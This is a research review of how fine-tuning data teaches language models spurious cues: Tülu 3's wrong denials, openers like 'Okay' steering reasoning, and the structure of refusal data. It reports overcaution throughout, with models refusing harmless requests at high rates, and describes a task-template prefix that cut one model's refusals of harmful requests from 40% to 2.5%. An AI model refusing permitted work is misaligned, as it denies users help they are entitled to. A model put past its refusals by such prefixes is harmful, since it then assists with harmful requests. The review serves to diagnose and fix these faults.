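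The developers' methods probably put all of this into the data. Jiang and colleagues traced the closing line to a formatting instruction for the model that generated the solutions, although they could not tell whether the developers meant Tülu 3 to learn it. *Tulu 3* describes asking GPT-4o for maths problems suited to particular personas, such as a machine-learning researcher, to make the problems more varied. That may be why a character became part of the trigger.

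### Denying true inventions

Another habit leads Tülu 3 to give wrong answers. About 250 CoCoNot prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The example replies correctly deny that the person invented it. But Tülu 3 also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when the question has the same form. These prompts make up fewer than three in 10,000 SFT examples.

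Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these false-invention examples, and with different numbers of added examples that simply answered a question about a true invention. Using fewer false-invention examples reduced wrong denials, and so did adding true ones. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions. The added examples provided a contrast that the original data lacked, between questions that call for a denial and questions that don't. This is similar to Gururangan and colleagues' earlier suggestion to balance words across classes.

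Models trained without the rest of CoCoNot denied true inventions less often, whatever the number of false-invention examples. The habit therefore seems to come from both the specific question form and a general tendency to contradict the user, learned from other prompts in the same dataset. An audit of only the invention questions would have missed that general tendency.

This is the best causal evidence in the study, because editing the data changed answers that were plainly right or wrong. However, the retrained models did not go through the full post-training process, so the experiments explain what SFT taught the model but not how strong the habit would be after reinforcement learning.

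The wrong denials may also depend on the question coming first in the conversation. When Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before it, the model gave fewer wrong denials, whatever those exchanges contained. Examples of correct answers helped most, but even examples of wrong denials left the rate lower than when the question was asked alone. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model learned to deny inventions when such a question opened the conversation, and that earlier text makes the prompt less like its training data. If so, single-question tests will overstate how often users see wrong denials in longer conversations.

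### Habits traced only by counting

For several other habits, Murray and colleagues found a likely source in the data but did not retrain the model without it. For example, Tülu 3 refuses many harmless questions about the iPhone 13, which was released two years before the base model's knowledge cutoff. A keyword search found several training examples containing refusals to give technical details about that phone. The developers presumably wanted the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions containing the phone's name. Because the name is so specific, this explanation is quite convincing even without an experiment.

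The explanation for unwanted code is less certain. Tülu 3 sometimes writes programs in reply to ordinary language questions that use formal vocabulary. Murray and colleagues used an automated tracing tool, TURF, to find the 1,000 descriptions of training replies that best matched "provides extensive code examples". In 831 cases, the prompt belonged to a group described as highly formal and elaborate. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from the CodeAlpaca dataset.

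The figure of 831 shows that prompts leading to code are often formal, but formality is a good cue for code only if formal prompts usually lead to code. The count for "elucidate" is closer to the evidence needed, but 85% of 2,000 is only about 1,700 uses, in a dataset with over 107,000 prompts. The word can explain little of the model's coding behaviour, so the cue would have to be formal style in general. Rewriting the coding prompts in plain language and retraining the model would test this.

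The AI company Goodfire ran a test of that kind on a different habit. After preference training, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire identified the training examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. The result also shows that preference data can introduce unwanted habits, even though the model isn't trained to copy its replies word for word.

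Other Tülu 3 habits show that a model may need only a few examples to learn a habit, and that the faults in the data can vary. Only 220 prompts teach the model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) created it. Tülu 3 sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2 too, and the tracing tool linked 212 of its 1,000 matches to questions about who made an AI model. The data also contain mistakes, such as a reply to a question about encouraging a child to read that begins with the title of an adventure story. Tülu 3 gave literary replies to simple questions like these about 8% of the time, which it learned from bad examples rather than from a missing boundary.

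### Formats that change how the model works

A habit can also be a whole problem-solving method. NuminaMath, one of the maths datasets in Tülu 3, makes up 6.8% of the SFT data. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. About 65% of its replies use sympy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it can invent the tool's output when it copies this method.

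The dataset sizes in *Tulu 3* allow a rough estimate of how useful LaTeX was as a cue for sympy. NuminaMath has 64,312 prompts, about 14,800 of them with LaTeX. The other maths datasets have about 270,000 prompts, only about 190 of them with LaTeX. If sympy is equally common in NuminaMath with and without LaTeX, and the other datasets never use it, then the example replies use sympy for about 64% of maths prompts with LaTeX and about 10% of those without. In this mixture, LaTeX therefore predicts quite well that the example reply will use a computer, even though it has no bearing on whether the problem needs one.

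Murray and colleagues tested the connection by adding LaTeX formatting to existing maths questions without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the results it invented were often wrong. Since only the formatting differed, it must have caused these changes. The researchers used counts as evidence that NuminaMath taught the model to respond this way, but they did not train a version with LaTeX spread evenly across the maths data.

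They ran a similar test on 1,500 logical-reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Tülu 3's training data include tasks where the model extracts information from a passage. These tasks contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and often include a request for a one-word answer. The researchers put the reasoning questions in this style but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often just one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The format seems to have made the model skip the working it would otherwise have written out.

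Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered the restyled questions with almost the same length and accuracy, so the new wording probably didn't just make the questions harder. This doesn't prove that the extraction tasks were responsible, because Qwen2 also has a different base model and was trained differently throughout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have been a closer comparison, and a version of Tülu 3 trained without the extraction tasks would have been better still.

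The same researchers found that Tülu 3 leaves out introductions such as "Sure, here is the code" when the prompt contains the words "Write a Python function". It also tends to give shorter answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. When asked in English how many planets there are, it names all eight and mentions Pluto, but in Malay it gives only the number.

A model's sensitivity to a format can't always be traced to its post-training data. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for standing instructions that were unrelated to the task but still changed a model's performance. Another model proposed instructions based on qualities such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The search kept the instructions that led to the most correct answers and varied them over several rounds.

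Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the resulting instructions, compared with 59.8% with a standard instruction to reason step by step. Other searches found irrelevant instructions that made models favour the first answer option or give even numbers. Batorski and colleagues did not connect these effects to training data. Almost any text may change a model's answers somewhat, so a change in performance after restyling a prompt does not show that a particular dataset caused it.

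### Similar failures in closed models

Murray and colleagues also looked for misplaced behaviours in commercial models current in late 2025. They used a search tool, SURF, which generates prompts, has a language model score the replies for a particular kind of failure, then generates more prompts like the ones that scored highest. The table shows the percentage of the final 75 prompts and replies in each search that showed the failure.

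| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Contradicting a correct user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
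| Unneeded maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

A value of 100 for refusals means the search ended with 75 harmless prompts that the model refused, out of thousands tried, so these values don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The comparison between models is also uncertain. The search built its prompts from features of Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made Tülu 3's faults easier to find. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate of contradictions, also helped to score the replies for them.

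The researchers reworded 45 of the highest-scoring prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. The models usually still failed in tens of percent of cases, so the failures were not one-off accidents. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced Claude models' failures, so people using those models through Anthropic's apps would probably have seen them less often than the table suggests.

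Individual responses from other models look much like the habits in Tülu 3. When given a short list of suggestions for different weather, each beginning with "if", GPT-5.1 replied with Python code. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming task that mentioned invoices and vouchers. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in a room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

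The most thoroughly tested case was simple addition. Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Murray and colleagues then tried many wordings of a similar sum, 20 times each. Haiku answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is 2+5=7 true?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear pattern in which wordings failed. Haiku evidently had the right sum, since it gave the sum right after saying "no", so something in the form of the question must have triggered the denial.

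This resembles Tülu 3's denial of true inventions, and the cause could be similar, perhaps training examples in which the right reply to a short factual question was usually a correction. Nobody outside the companies can check, because the training data for these commercial models are not public. The tests show that wording controls the behaviour, but the link to post-training data is only inferred by analogy with Tülu 3.

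### Sentence patterns that stand in for subjects

The grammatical pattern of a sentence, such as an adverb followed by a verb, a name and another verb, can act as a trigger, as well as a particular word or layout. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models learn to associate such patterns with subject areas, which they call domains. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples made from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern.

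The sentences were deliberately vague. One pattern for linking a place to its country produced "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", with the place before it and the country as the answer. The researchers then tested each fact with its own pattern and with a pattern from a different domain. They also changed the wording in several ways. The results for the largest instruction-tuned model were as follows:

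| Wording of the test prompt | Accuracy with the fact's own pattern | Accuracy with another domain's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms, same grammar | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Opposites, same grammar | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the original words, the smaller instruction-tuned models fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51. Shaib and colleagues created the link between pattern and domain themselves, and the models learned it, so the result is causal in one important sense. Having learned that a county is in Iran did not help a model much when the sentence followed the pattern it had learned to link with occupations.

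Their interpretation, that grammar can override meaning, needs more caution. The vague sentences do not state which relation they are about, so apart from the name, the pattern was the model's only indication of whether to give a country, an author or a founder. Using it was a sensible way to solve the training task. The test with opposites is also less revealing than it seems. One of its sentences has the subject "lack a superficial detachment" from the answer, which more or less means being connected to it. Random words, which clearly destroyed the meaning, brought accuracy down to 0.13, although Shaib and colleagues open with an example in which a model still answers a nonsensical question about Paris with "France".

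They also looked for the effect in data they had not designed, using the templated tasks of the FLAN collection, part of which is in the Tülu 3 data. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 on "in-domain" templates to 0.48 on "cross-domain" ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36 and GPT-4o-mini's from 1.00 to 0.44. Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 0.33, and on an inference task it fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers.

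These drops are hard to interpret because of how the researchers sorted the templates. For each item, they called a template in-domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording and cross-domain if it did not. Replacing a few words with synonyms would probably leave a difficult template difficult, so some drop would appear even if no link between grammar and subject existed. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on FLAN.

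Finally, the researchers tested whether a sentence pattern from one part of the data could stop a model from refusing. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When they put an instruction from a step-by-step reasoning task before each request, refusals fell to 2.5%. They suggest that the model associates that pattern with tasks it never refuses.

Grammar does not seem to be the main cause, because a version of the reasoning instruction with synonyms reduced refusals only to 35.7%, compared with 2.5% for the original. A paraphrase with different grammar had about the same effect as the synonyms, at 34.9%. Versions with opposites or random words lowered refusals to around 20%, perhaps because the strange text confused the model. Adding instructions from maths tasks raised refusals in eight of ten conditions. The original reasoning instruction asked the model to make up a question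 for a given answer. This changes what the user is requesting, which probably explains much of the fall to 2.5%.

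## How does the opening change the rest of the answer?

An opener becomes part of the input for the rest of the reply. Haiku 4.5, for example, called a correct sum incorrect after starting its reply with "No". An opener can also improve the answer. One base model solved nearly twice as many competition maths problems when its replies started with two well-chosen tokens.

### Two factors in every reply

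Call the prompt *q*, the opener *c* and the rest of the reply *y*. The probability of the whole reply is

$$\pi_\theta(c, y \mid q) = \pi_\theta(c \mid q)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid q, c)$$

The probability of a response is the probability that the model begins with its opener, multiplied by the probability that the model continues with the rest of the response after that opener. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it splits into two terms, and a single example trains both. Training on a worked solution that begins "Okay" makes the model more likely to begin with "Okay", and also more likely to work through the problem after "Okay". If nearly all the worked solutions in a dataset begin with that word, the dataset has few examples of working through a problem without it.

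Wang and colleagues applied this split to Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI. They sampled four replies to each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and sorted the replies by how they began. The prompt ended without a full stop, so most replies began with one.

| Opening | Share of replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
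| Full stop, then a single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the last column weighted by the shares: 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6, or 41.5%. If the blank line causes better answers, the model could score far higher by opening with it more often, without changing how it continues.

The table can't establish that, because the model might use the blank line mainly on problems it finds easy. On the 340 problems where it used both kinds of opening, replies with the blank line were right 47 percentage points more often, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. Researchers can test the effect directly by prefilling, which means they supply the opener and the model writes the rest. This fixes *c*, so only the second factor remains to be measured. With the full stop and blank line prefilled on every problem, accuracy was 76.6%.

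### An early answer and its justification

The best-known account of a harmful opening is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds, which asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in over 95% of replies. ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%, and both always went on to justify the wrong answer.

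GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues repeated this check for the other wrong answers, and in new conversations ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They call this hallucination snowballing because one error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

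Their explanation starts with the limited computation a model can do for each token. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) cannot test large numbers for primality in one step, so a first token of "Yes" or "No" is partly a guess. Once "No" is in the reply, the most likely continuation is a reason for "No", and a false factorisation fits better there than a true statement that contradicts the "No". The model was trained to continue text that other people had written, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of association, with a false premise or repeated wrong answers in the text strengthening the link to a false continuation.

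When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the models reasoned before answering, error rates fell sharply, to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 included a claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately. Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference.

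These error rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions. The right answer was "yes" for every number and "no" for every senator and flight question, so a model that merely favoured the wrong word would do terribly. The right answer to every check on factors was also "no", which could make a model that favours "no" seem to recognise its mistakes. The models are also long out of date. Zhang and colleagues' suggested fix is still relevant to demonstration data, though. They proposed training on examples that give a wrong solution, retract it and then give the right one. A dataset in which every reply is right from the first word has no examples of recovering from a bad start.

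### Two tokens that bring out worked solutions

Wang and colleagues looked for openings that would improve a base model's reasoning. They listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to produce, then used each one to sample 16 replies to each of 30 training problems. They chose the opening whose replies agreed most often on the final answer, without using the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". In a wider test of 500 openings, the best scored only 1.1 percentage points higher than the chosen one.

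The table compares the base model, the same model with this opener prefilled, and a version that the Allen Institute trained with reinforcement learning (RL) directly from the base model. All three received the same prompt. GSM8K contains school maths problems, AMC and AIME contain harder competition problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with opener | RL version |
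|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

In one problem, a school has 834 music students, two-thirds of the total, and the model must find the total. When Wang and colleagues started the reply with a line break and "Answer", the model wrote 1002 and stopped. With "Okay", it worked through the problem and correctly reached 1251.

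The opener seems to make an existing ability more reliable. Given 16 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, the base model solved 94.0% of problems at least once without the opener and 95.4% with it. Without the opener, though, it often began in a way that led to a bare guess.

Neither half of the opener, the blank line or "Okay", is essential. The blank line works alone mainly because the model follows it with "Okay" 95% of the time. Starting with "Okay" and no blank line gave 74.9%, although the model would almost never start that way itself. The word ranked 542nd on average among possible first tokens. So an opener can have a very low probability and still lead to good continuations.

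Alibaba's Qwen3-14B also improved on MATH-500, from 72% to 87%, when its replies began with "Alright,". But an opening chosen for maths doesn't necessarily help with other tasks. The same opening lowered the model's accuracy on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 86.3% to 82.6%.

### Is it only longer answers, and does the word have to come first?

Replies with the "Okay" opener averaged 6,700 tokens, compared with 4,800 without it, so the gain might just come from writing more. Wang and colleagues tested this by cutting every reply off at the same number of tokens, and the "Okay" replies still scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. They also found that some other openers made replies about twice as long as the "Okay" replies but scored below the plain base model.

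They also compared the opener with a majority vote over several ordinary replies. It took nine ordinary replies to match one that began with "Okay", and those nine used 6.7 times as many tokens in total. An opening did not work simply because it was unusual. Ten random openings scored between 27% and 47%, and adding a random token after the blank line removed most of the blank line's benefit.

The effect of a stock phrase depends heavily on its position. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of one of the first six paragraphs of a reply. Accuracy was about 70% when the word opened the first or second paragraph and 23% to 30% when it opened one of the next four, compared with 38% without it.

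To see how "Okay" affected the model internally, the researchers compared the model's internal states during a reply with its states while processing training documents. The word made the states more like those for synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models. This similarity lasted for at least the next 128 tokens when the word was inserted early, but soon faded when it was inserted later. The evidence is only correlational, but it fits the accuracy results.

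Other openers moved the model toward other kinds of text, such as refusals after an apology. "To" led to textbook-style solutions, which were right 57% of the time. Only 5% of them contained a phrase about checking the work, compared with 97% of "Okay" replies. A line break followed by "Problem" made the model's states more like those for documents about how to reason. Accuracy with this opener was 6.3%. In one such reply, the model restated the task and listed the steps but never calculated anything.

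### Editing the training data

The reasoning traces, 83% of which open with "Okay", are part of Olmo's mid-training data. Mid-training is a late stage of building a base model, in which the developer trains it on a smaller, selected mixture of documents. To test whether "Okay" has its effect because it opens so many of these traces, Wang and colleagues edited the mixture and repeated the mid-training.

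They began each run from the model as it stood just before mid-training, and kept the order of the documents, the settings and the random seed the same. Each run used 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the usual amount, so accuracy was lower throughout. They trained on three versions of the data:

1. The original mixture.
2. A "rename" mixture, in which "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere, including in ordinary prose.
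3. A "redirect" mixture, which started from the renamed data and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a set of short question-and-answer documents.

The results on MATH-500, with each word prefilled after a full stop and blank line, were as follows:

| Opener | Original | Rename | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
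| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |
| "Alright" | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |

After training on the original data, the model was asked to factor an algebraic expression and continued the opening "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used the word to mean a bird or a food in other contexts.

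Renaming cut the probability of "Okay" after the blank line from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million, but the word still improved accuracy. The edit had reduced the first factor in the equation almost to nothing and left the second largely intact. "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training, so the model had probably learned the association from earlier text. Wang and colleagues had to give the word a competing use to break that association. After the redirect edit, the model followed "Okay" with an unrelated question and answered that instead, while "Hmm" and "Alright" worked as well as before.

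"Hmm" begins only 13 of the 148,607 traces, yet it was almost as effective as "Okay" on the original data. Even before mid-training, the model tended to follow both words with first-person uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". A word can evidently become a reasoning opener through its other uses, even if it opens few worked solutions.

Accuracy without an opener also rose, from 13.8% to 26.7%, so the edits did more than change the effect of one word. They made the model less likely to begin with "Okay" and more likely to begin with "To", which may have helped, though Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause. Each mixture was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little. But a general improvement of about 13 points could not explain the rise in accuracy with "Chicken" or the collapse with "Okay".

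The renaming result also held in a run on the full 100 billion tokens. "Chicken" scored 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage, and "Okay" scored 75.1%. In another pair of edits, the researchers renamed "Alright" to "Duck" and then redirected "Alright" to other text, with similar results.

The researchers repeated the experiment on SmolLM3-3B, whose mixture has far fewer reasoning traces, so renaming changed only about 1,500 openings in 1.7 million documents. "Chicken" still rose from 1.1% to 11.7%, although "Okay" remained ahead at 19.0%. When they increased the share of traces from 0.55% to 10% of the training tokens, the two words became equally effective, at about 26%. So a fairly small number of repeated openings can create a cue, and more repetition makes it stronger.

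In SmolLM3's traces, "Okay" usually comes right after a marker that opens the model's reasoning. After the redirect edit on the larger share of traces, "Okay" scored 25.0% when it followed that marker and 2.4% when it followed a blank line. The model had learned to continue the same word differently depending on where it appeared. This matters for assistants because a chat template puts the same marker before every reply.

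The researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout Olmo's 10-billion-token mixture, then tested both phrases as instructions by placing them after "Think" in the prompt, with no opener prefilled. The nonsense phrase came to work about as well as the real one. Accuracy rose from 6.4% to 16.5% with "Think duck duck goose" and from 12.2% to 14.9% with "Think step by step".

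This result is less striking than the one for "Chicken" because both phrases gave low accuracy, and "step by step" had originally scored only about six points higher than nonsense. "Step by step" also kept its effect after the researchers removed it from the data, as "Okay" had. The experiment shows that a phrase can come to work like an instruction because of the text that appears with it in training data, but it doesn't show that the meaning of "step by step" is irrelevant.

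### What reinforcement learning changes

If a base model can already solve a problem after the right opening, reinforcement learning may only need to make that opening more common. In runs by Wang and colleagues, the probability that Olmo opened with "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability that Qwen3-14B opened with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same preceding text, the trained and base models differed most at the first two tokens and made similar predictions after that. This fits Meng and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B.

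To find out which part of the reply produced the gain, Wang and colleagues had one model write the opening and the other finish it. The opening was everything up to the first blank line, plus two tokens.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

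The base model did as well as the RL model when it continued from the RL model's opening. The second row is harder to interpret because many of the base model's short replies may have contained no blank line. If so, the "opening" could already include a wrong final answer, leaving the RL model little chance to correct it.

Two further experiments support this. When the researchers prefilled the opener throughout reinforcement learning, accuracy started high and improved little with more training. They also changed one of the base model's weight matrices so that the model would produce the opener on its own, which recovered most of the gain from prefilling.

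So on MATH-500, reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made a useful opener more likely. It added something more on the harder problems of AIME 2024, where the RL version of Olmo-3-7B scored 35.2%, compared with 23.3% for the base model with the opener. These models had no SFT before reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer post-training could teach abilities that no opener would bring out.

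### From mid-training to fine-tuned models

All these edits were to mid-training documents, not SFT demonstrations. Both kinds of training raise the probability of the next token, so demonstrations should be able to create cues in the same way. But SFT typically uses far less data and starts from a model that already has many associations with ordinary words. No one yet knows how many demonstrations it would take to create or redirect a cue.

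The effect also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found no opener that helped Llama-3.1-8B. With the standard prompt, 94% of its replies contained no answer the grading program could find. When they added four worked examples to the prompt, accuracy reached about 19%, and every opener they tried lowered it. Llama's training data may have contained fewer reasoning traces with a common opening, but Meta has not released the data, so outsiders cannot check.

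Post-trained models often have less to gain. The opener raised the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B only from 92.1% to 93.7% on MATH-500, and made no real difference to the version trained to reason at length. It raised Qwen3-4B more, from 84.2% to 91.7%, with reasoning mode off.

*Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs that which opener helps depends on the training data. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B an empty reasoning section, which normally makes it answer directly, followed by a new tag and an opener. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 92.3% with "Okay", the usual start of the model's reasoning, and 82.2% with "We", about the same as with reasoning off. A different model, whose reasoning traces begin "We need", improved from 82.4% to 88.8% with "We". The study did not report results for "Okay" on that second model or edit any training data, so the comparison is suggestive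 at best.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about fine-tuned models in *Beyond the Opening*. They studied three small models trained on the replies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The small models usually begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and "Okay" and "Alright" lead to much longer reasoning. An obvious explanation is that "Okay" changes the next few sentences, which then change the rest. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced only the first token of existing replies, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue from there.

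The first token still affected the length and accuracy of the rest of the answer. On GSM8K, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The opposite change could help on harder problems. When the Llama-based model had begun a MATH-500 solution with "To" or "First", switching to "Okay" lengthened the remaining reasoning from 278 tokens to 1,992 and raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.8%. The effect on length was much weaker in programming, where switching to a short-reasoning opener cut the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%.

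Liu and colleagues then looked for where the first token still had an effect by comparing the model's predictions under two different first tokens, with the rest of the text held the same. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. At these positions, the models also tended to give the first token more weight through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text.

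Blocking attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" replies by 51% to 96%. An opener can therefore directly affect a reply long after the opening sentences, because the model keeps attending to it. Liu and colleagues suggest that during training, models learn to associate certain words with long reasoning, but they did not edit the data to test this. All three models also learned from the same teacher, so they may share its patterns.

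## What do fixed refusal sentences teach a model?

A model that learns to begin too readily with "I'm sorry, but I can't" will refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In 2026, two research groups tried to find the cause by changing refusal data in different ways.

### What refusals in open datasets contain

von Recum and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it declines all or part of a request. They divided their two groups, "cannot" and "should not", into 16 categories and sorted 8,650 refusals from public datasets among them. Besides law and privacy, the "should not" categories cover dangerous information, offensive material and anything the developer's system message forbids. The "cannot" categories include questions with a false premise and requests for images from a model that can't produce them. Fixed "I don't know" replies come under "cannot" too.

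Many refusals fit more than one category. A model might refuse to make an indecent picture both because of the content and because it can't draw. Annotators gave 27.5% of the refusals more than one label, and the true share may be higher, since each annotator checked a single label that GPT-4o had suggested. Appeals to ethics appeared alongside other reasons so often that von Recum and colleagues did not make ethics a category.

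The collection also has no refusals about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and few that depend on a developer's instructions, because most public datasets contain no system messages. A developer who used only these sources would rely on the model to extend its refusals to new subjects. A model that does this easily may also extend them to harmless requests, as Tülu 3 does with the iPhone 13.

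### Separating the refusal from its reason

Safety-Tuned LLaMAs is a public dataset of harmful prompts and safe replies. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that 1,922 of its 2,163 replies (89%) begin with a refusal statement and then give a rationale. The average reply is 377 characters long, enough for a few sentences.

Kim and Kim took 256 examples from this dataset and had a Llama model rewrite the replies in several ways, changing as little else as possible. Some versions kept both the statement and the rationale, with the statement at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Others kept only one of the two. They combined each version with the same 1,024 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and fine-tuned four base models on each mixture.

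The tests for false refusals used XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" XSTest has 250 of these prompts, written by hand and checked by experts, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. A language model judged whether each reply complied. The table shows the share of XSTest prompts each model complied with.

| Form of the refusals in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
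|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Rationale, then statement | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Rationale only, naming the request | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The most common structure in the original data gave the worst result in three of the four models. Moving the refusal statement to the end reduced false refusals, and removing it reduced them further. Rationales that named the requested act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", worked best. With generic rationales, such as "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal", Llama's compliance was 0.66. Generic rationales are partly boilerplate themselves, because they fit almost any harmful request.

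The judge's strictness may explain part of the gap. One reply apologised for having no physical abilities, then gave tips on shooting a goal in football, and Kim and Kim treat this as a failure to comply. Models trained on refusal statements probably apologise more, so the judge may have marked them down for some usable answers. Still, the judge agreed well with human evaluators on the rationale-only model's replies.

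Safety fell only slightly. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, Llama's compliance rate rose from 0.02 with the statement first to 0.06 with the rationale alone, or about four more requests. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies, the rate rose from 0.00 to 0.02. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the rate was 0.02 in both cases.

Kim and Kim also ran four benchmarks that include requests worded to get around a model's training. Models trained on the rationale alone did about as well on these as models trained on both the rationale and the refusal statement. Llama and Mistral models trained on the statement alone did worse, complying 25% and 27% of the time on average, compared with 20% and 15% for the rationale alone. The rationale may therefore give some protection that the statement alone doesn't.

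Several further checks support the main result:

- **Length.** One-sentence rationales, about as long as the refusal statements, worked roughly as well as full ones.
- **Model size.** The gap appeared in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 0.50 of the XSTest prompts after training on both parts and 0.75 after training on the rationale alone.
- **Amount of data.** Increasing the safety examples to 2,048 did not change the order of the results.
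- **No training at all.** Kim and Kim also used the prompting method of Lin and colleagues, with five example exchanges, three of them refusals. Llama's compliance was 0.52 when the refusals had both parts and 0.81 when they had only the rationale.

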